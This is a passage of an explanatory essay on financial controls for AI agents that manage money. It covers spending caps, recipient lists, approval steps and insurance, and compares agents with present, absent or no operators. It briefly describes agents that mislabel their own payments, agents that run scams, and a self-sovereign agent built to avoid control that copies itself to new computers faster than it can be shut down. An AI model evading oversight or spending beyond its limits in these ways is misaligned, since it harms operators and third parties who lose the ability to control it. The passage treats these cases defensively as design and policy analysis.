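That works if the failures are independent. If all 1,000 agents run the same model and one fault makes them all fail, the underwriter has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $8 million. The average loss is the same, but $100,000 in premiums can't cover an $8 million loss. This is a realistic worry because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They believe the largest disasters, including a loss of control over AI, would need special institutions and government backing.

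Hua and colleagues tested their proposal only in a simulation, and several of them work for companies that build services for agents. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that the team regards accurate pricing as the main obstacle. The scheme also repays only the agent's customer, so people outside the deal, such as the victims of a scam that the agent ran successfully, would get nothing.

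### A policy for an agent with $50,000

These controls work best in combination. Suppose the operator of an online shop wants an agent to manage $50,000. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents may not need money, only permission to spend it. Following that advice, the operator keeps $46,500 in a reserve that the agent can't touch and puts $3,500 in a spending account, topping it up once a week. The bank enforces these rules:

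| Payment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to $100, to a recipient on the list | The bank pays at once |
| $100 to $500, to a recipient on the list | The bank waits 24 hours, and the operator can cancel |
| Over $500, or to anyone not on the list | The bank pays only if the operator approves |
| Over $5,000, or any change to these rules | The operator and a second person must both approve |

Without approval, the agent can also spend no more than $500 in any 24 hours. Approved payments come from the reserve.

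This policy deals well with the accidents described so far. If the agent tries to send everything to a stranger, the operator sees the request first. If it gets stuck repeating a $100 order, the bank stops it after five. If the operator dies or loses interest, nobody refills the spending account, so the agent can spend at most $3,500 more. Automatic refills would remove that last protection, so an operator who arranges them should make the permission expire every month unless a person renews it.

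### Small payments that add up

The policy has a serious gap in how it handles small, repeated payments. An agent that pays $100 a day to one recipient on the list uses only a fifth of its daily allowance and never triggers a delay or a request for approval. In a year it pays that recipient $36,500, or 73% of the original $50,000. The operator refills the account every week but may see only that the agent has spent a normal amount.

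To solve this, the operator needs a separate limit on what each recipient can receive over a longer period, such as $1,000 in any 90 days. The agent can then still place a $60 order for printer paper, but an eleventh payment of $100 within 90 days goes to the operator for review. Even if the agent uses the full allowance each time, it can pay one recipient at most $5,000 in a year without review. Getting the same result by lowering the daily cap would require a cap of about $13.70, which would block the paper order. The landlord and the main supplier would need higher limits.

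An agent can still overspend without exceeding the limit for any one recipient if it spreads its payments across several. If it pays $10 a day to each of ten websites for advertising, each site receives $900 in 90 days, just under the limit, and the yearly bill is again $36,500. So the operator also needs a limit for each purpose, such as $2,000 on advertising in any 90 days, which this agent would reach after 20 days. The operator should assign the purpose when adding a recipient to the list, because the agent may mislabel its own payments. The weekly refill is a good time to check the totals by recipient and by purpose.

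Such totals are enough for most purchases, because the most an operator can lose on $500 worth of useless napkins is $500. But spending on politics, research and media can harm people outside the transaction, even when the agent gets what it paid for. At the earlier price of $16 per thousand views, $36,500 buys almost 2.3 million ad views, and a cap designed to protect the operator's balance doesn't check whether the public should see those ads.

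For these categories, it makes sense to bring the person back:

- Political spending starts at zero. A named person approves each payment and appears as the payer wherever the law requires one.
- For research, a person chooses the projects, and the researchers may publish whatever they find. The grant names both the agent and its operator. Money for studies of the agent's own safety goes into a fund whose projects others select.
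- The agent may advertise the shop's products within its total, but a person approves ads about public issues and any payment to a journalist or online creator.

An ordinary shop makes few such payments, so these approvals take little time. Recognising the payments is harder. A payment to a food blogger may be for a recipe video or a remark about a new tax, but a bank sees only the blogger's name. An operator can reduce this problem by approving the contract as well as the payment.

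### Three kinds of agent

All these rules depend on somebody setting them. The table compares how the controls work for an agent with an active operator, an agent whose operator has gone, and a self-sovereign agent built to avoid control.

| Control | Agent with an operator | Operator has gone | Built to avoid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps | Limit losses, if someone outside the agent enforces them | Slow the spending until the money runs out | None, unless a seller or exchange imposes them |
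| Recipient lists | Block strangers | Still block strangers, but nobody can correct the list | None, though sellers can refuse the agent |
| Escalation | Works if the operator reads the requests | Blocks the payment if silence means no | None |
| Delay | Works if the operator checks in time | Helps only if a bank or court steps in | None, except escrow that a seller demands |
| Split keys | Protect the reserve | Work if enough other keyholders remain | None |
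| Identifiers | Lead to the operator | Lead to somebody who can't act | Missing or false, which is a reason to refuse the agent |
| Freezing | Stops further losses | Often the best remedy | Works on bank money and stablecoins, once someone finds them |
| Bond or insurance | Pays for covered losses up to a limit | A bond remains, but insurance ends when the premiums stop | None |

An agent whose operator has gone is much less dangerous if the operator prepared for their absence. Expiring cards and weekly refills stop it without anyone having to notice. If the operator left it with the only key to a large balance, the outcome depends on whether someone can freeze its money.

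No control in the table can stop an agent that is built to avoid control, holds a currency without an issuer, and buys computing power from sellers who don't ask who it is. Banks and large suppliers can keep it small by refusing to deal with it. To stop it, people would have to shut down the computers it runs on faster than it copies itself to new ones.

The controls can also fail when an agent has an active operator who wants the harm. Someone who tells an agent to run a scam can raise its caps and approve every payment that the software flags. The operator's limits then don't protect anyone else, so limits that the operator can't change have to come from banks, shops and the law.

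Limits on individual agents also cannot prevent harm that comes from many agents together. If 1,000 agents with different operators each spend $100 a day promoting the same token, the total is $36.5 million a year, but each operator sees only an ordinary advertising bill. Chan and colleagues warn that some effects of agents become visible only across many cases. In this example, the advertising platform would be better placed to notice than any of the operators.
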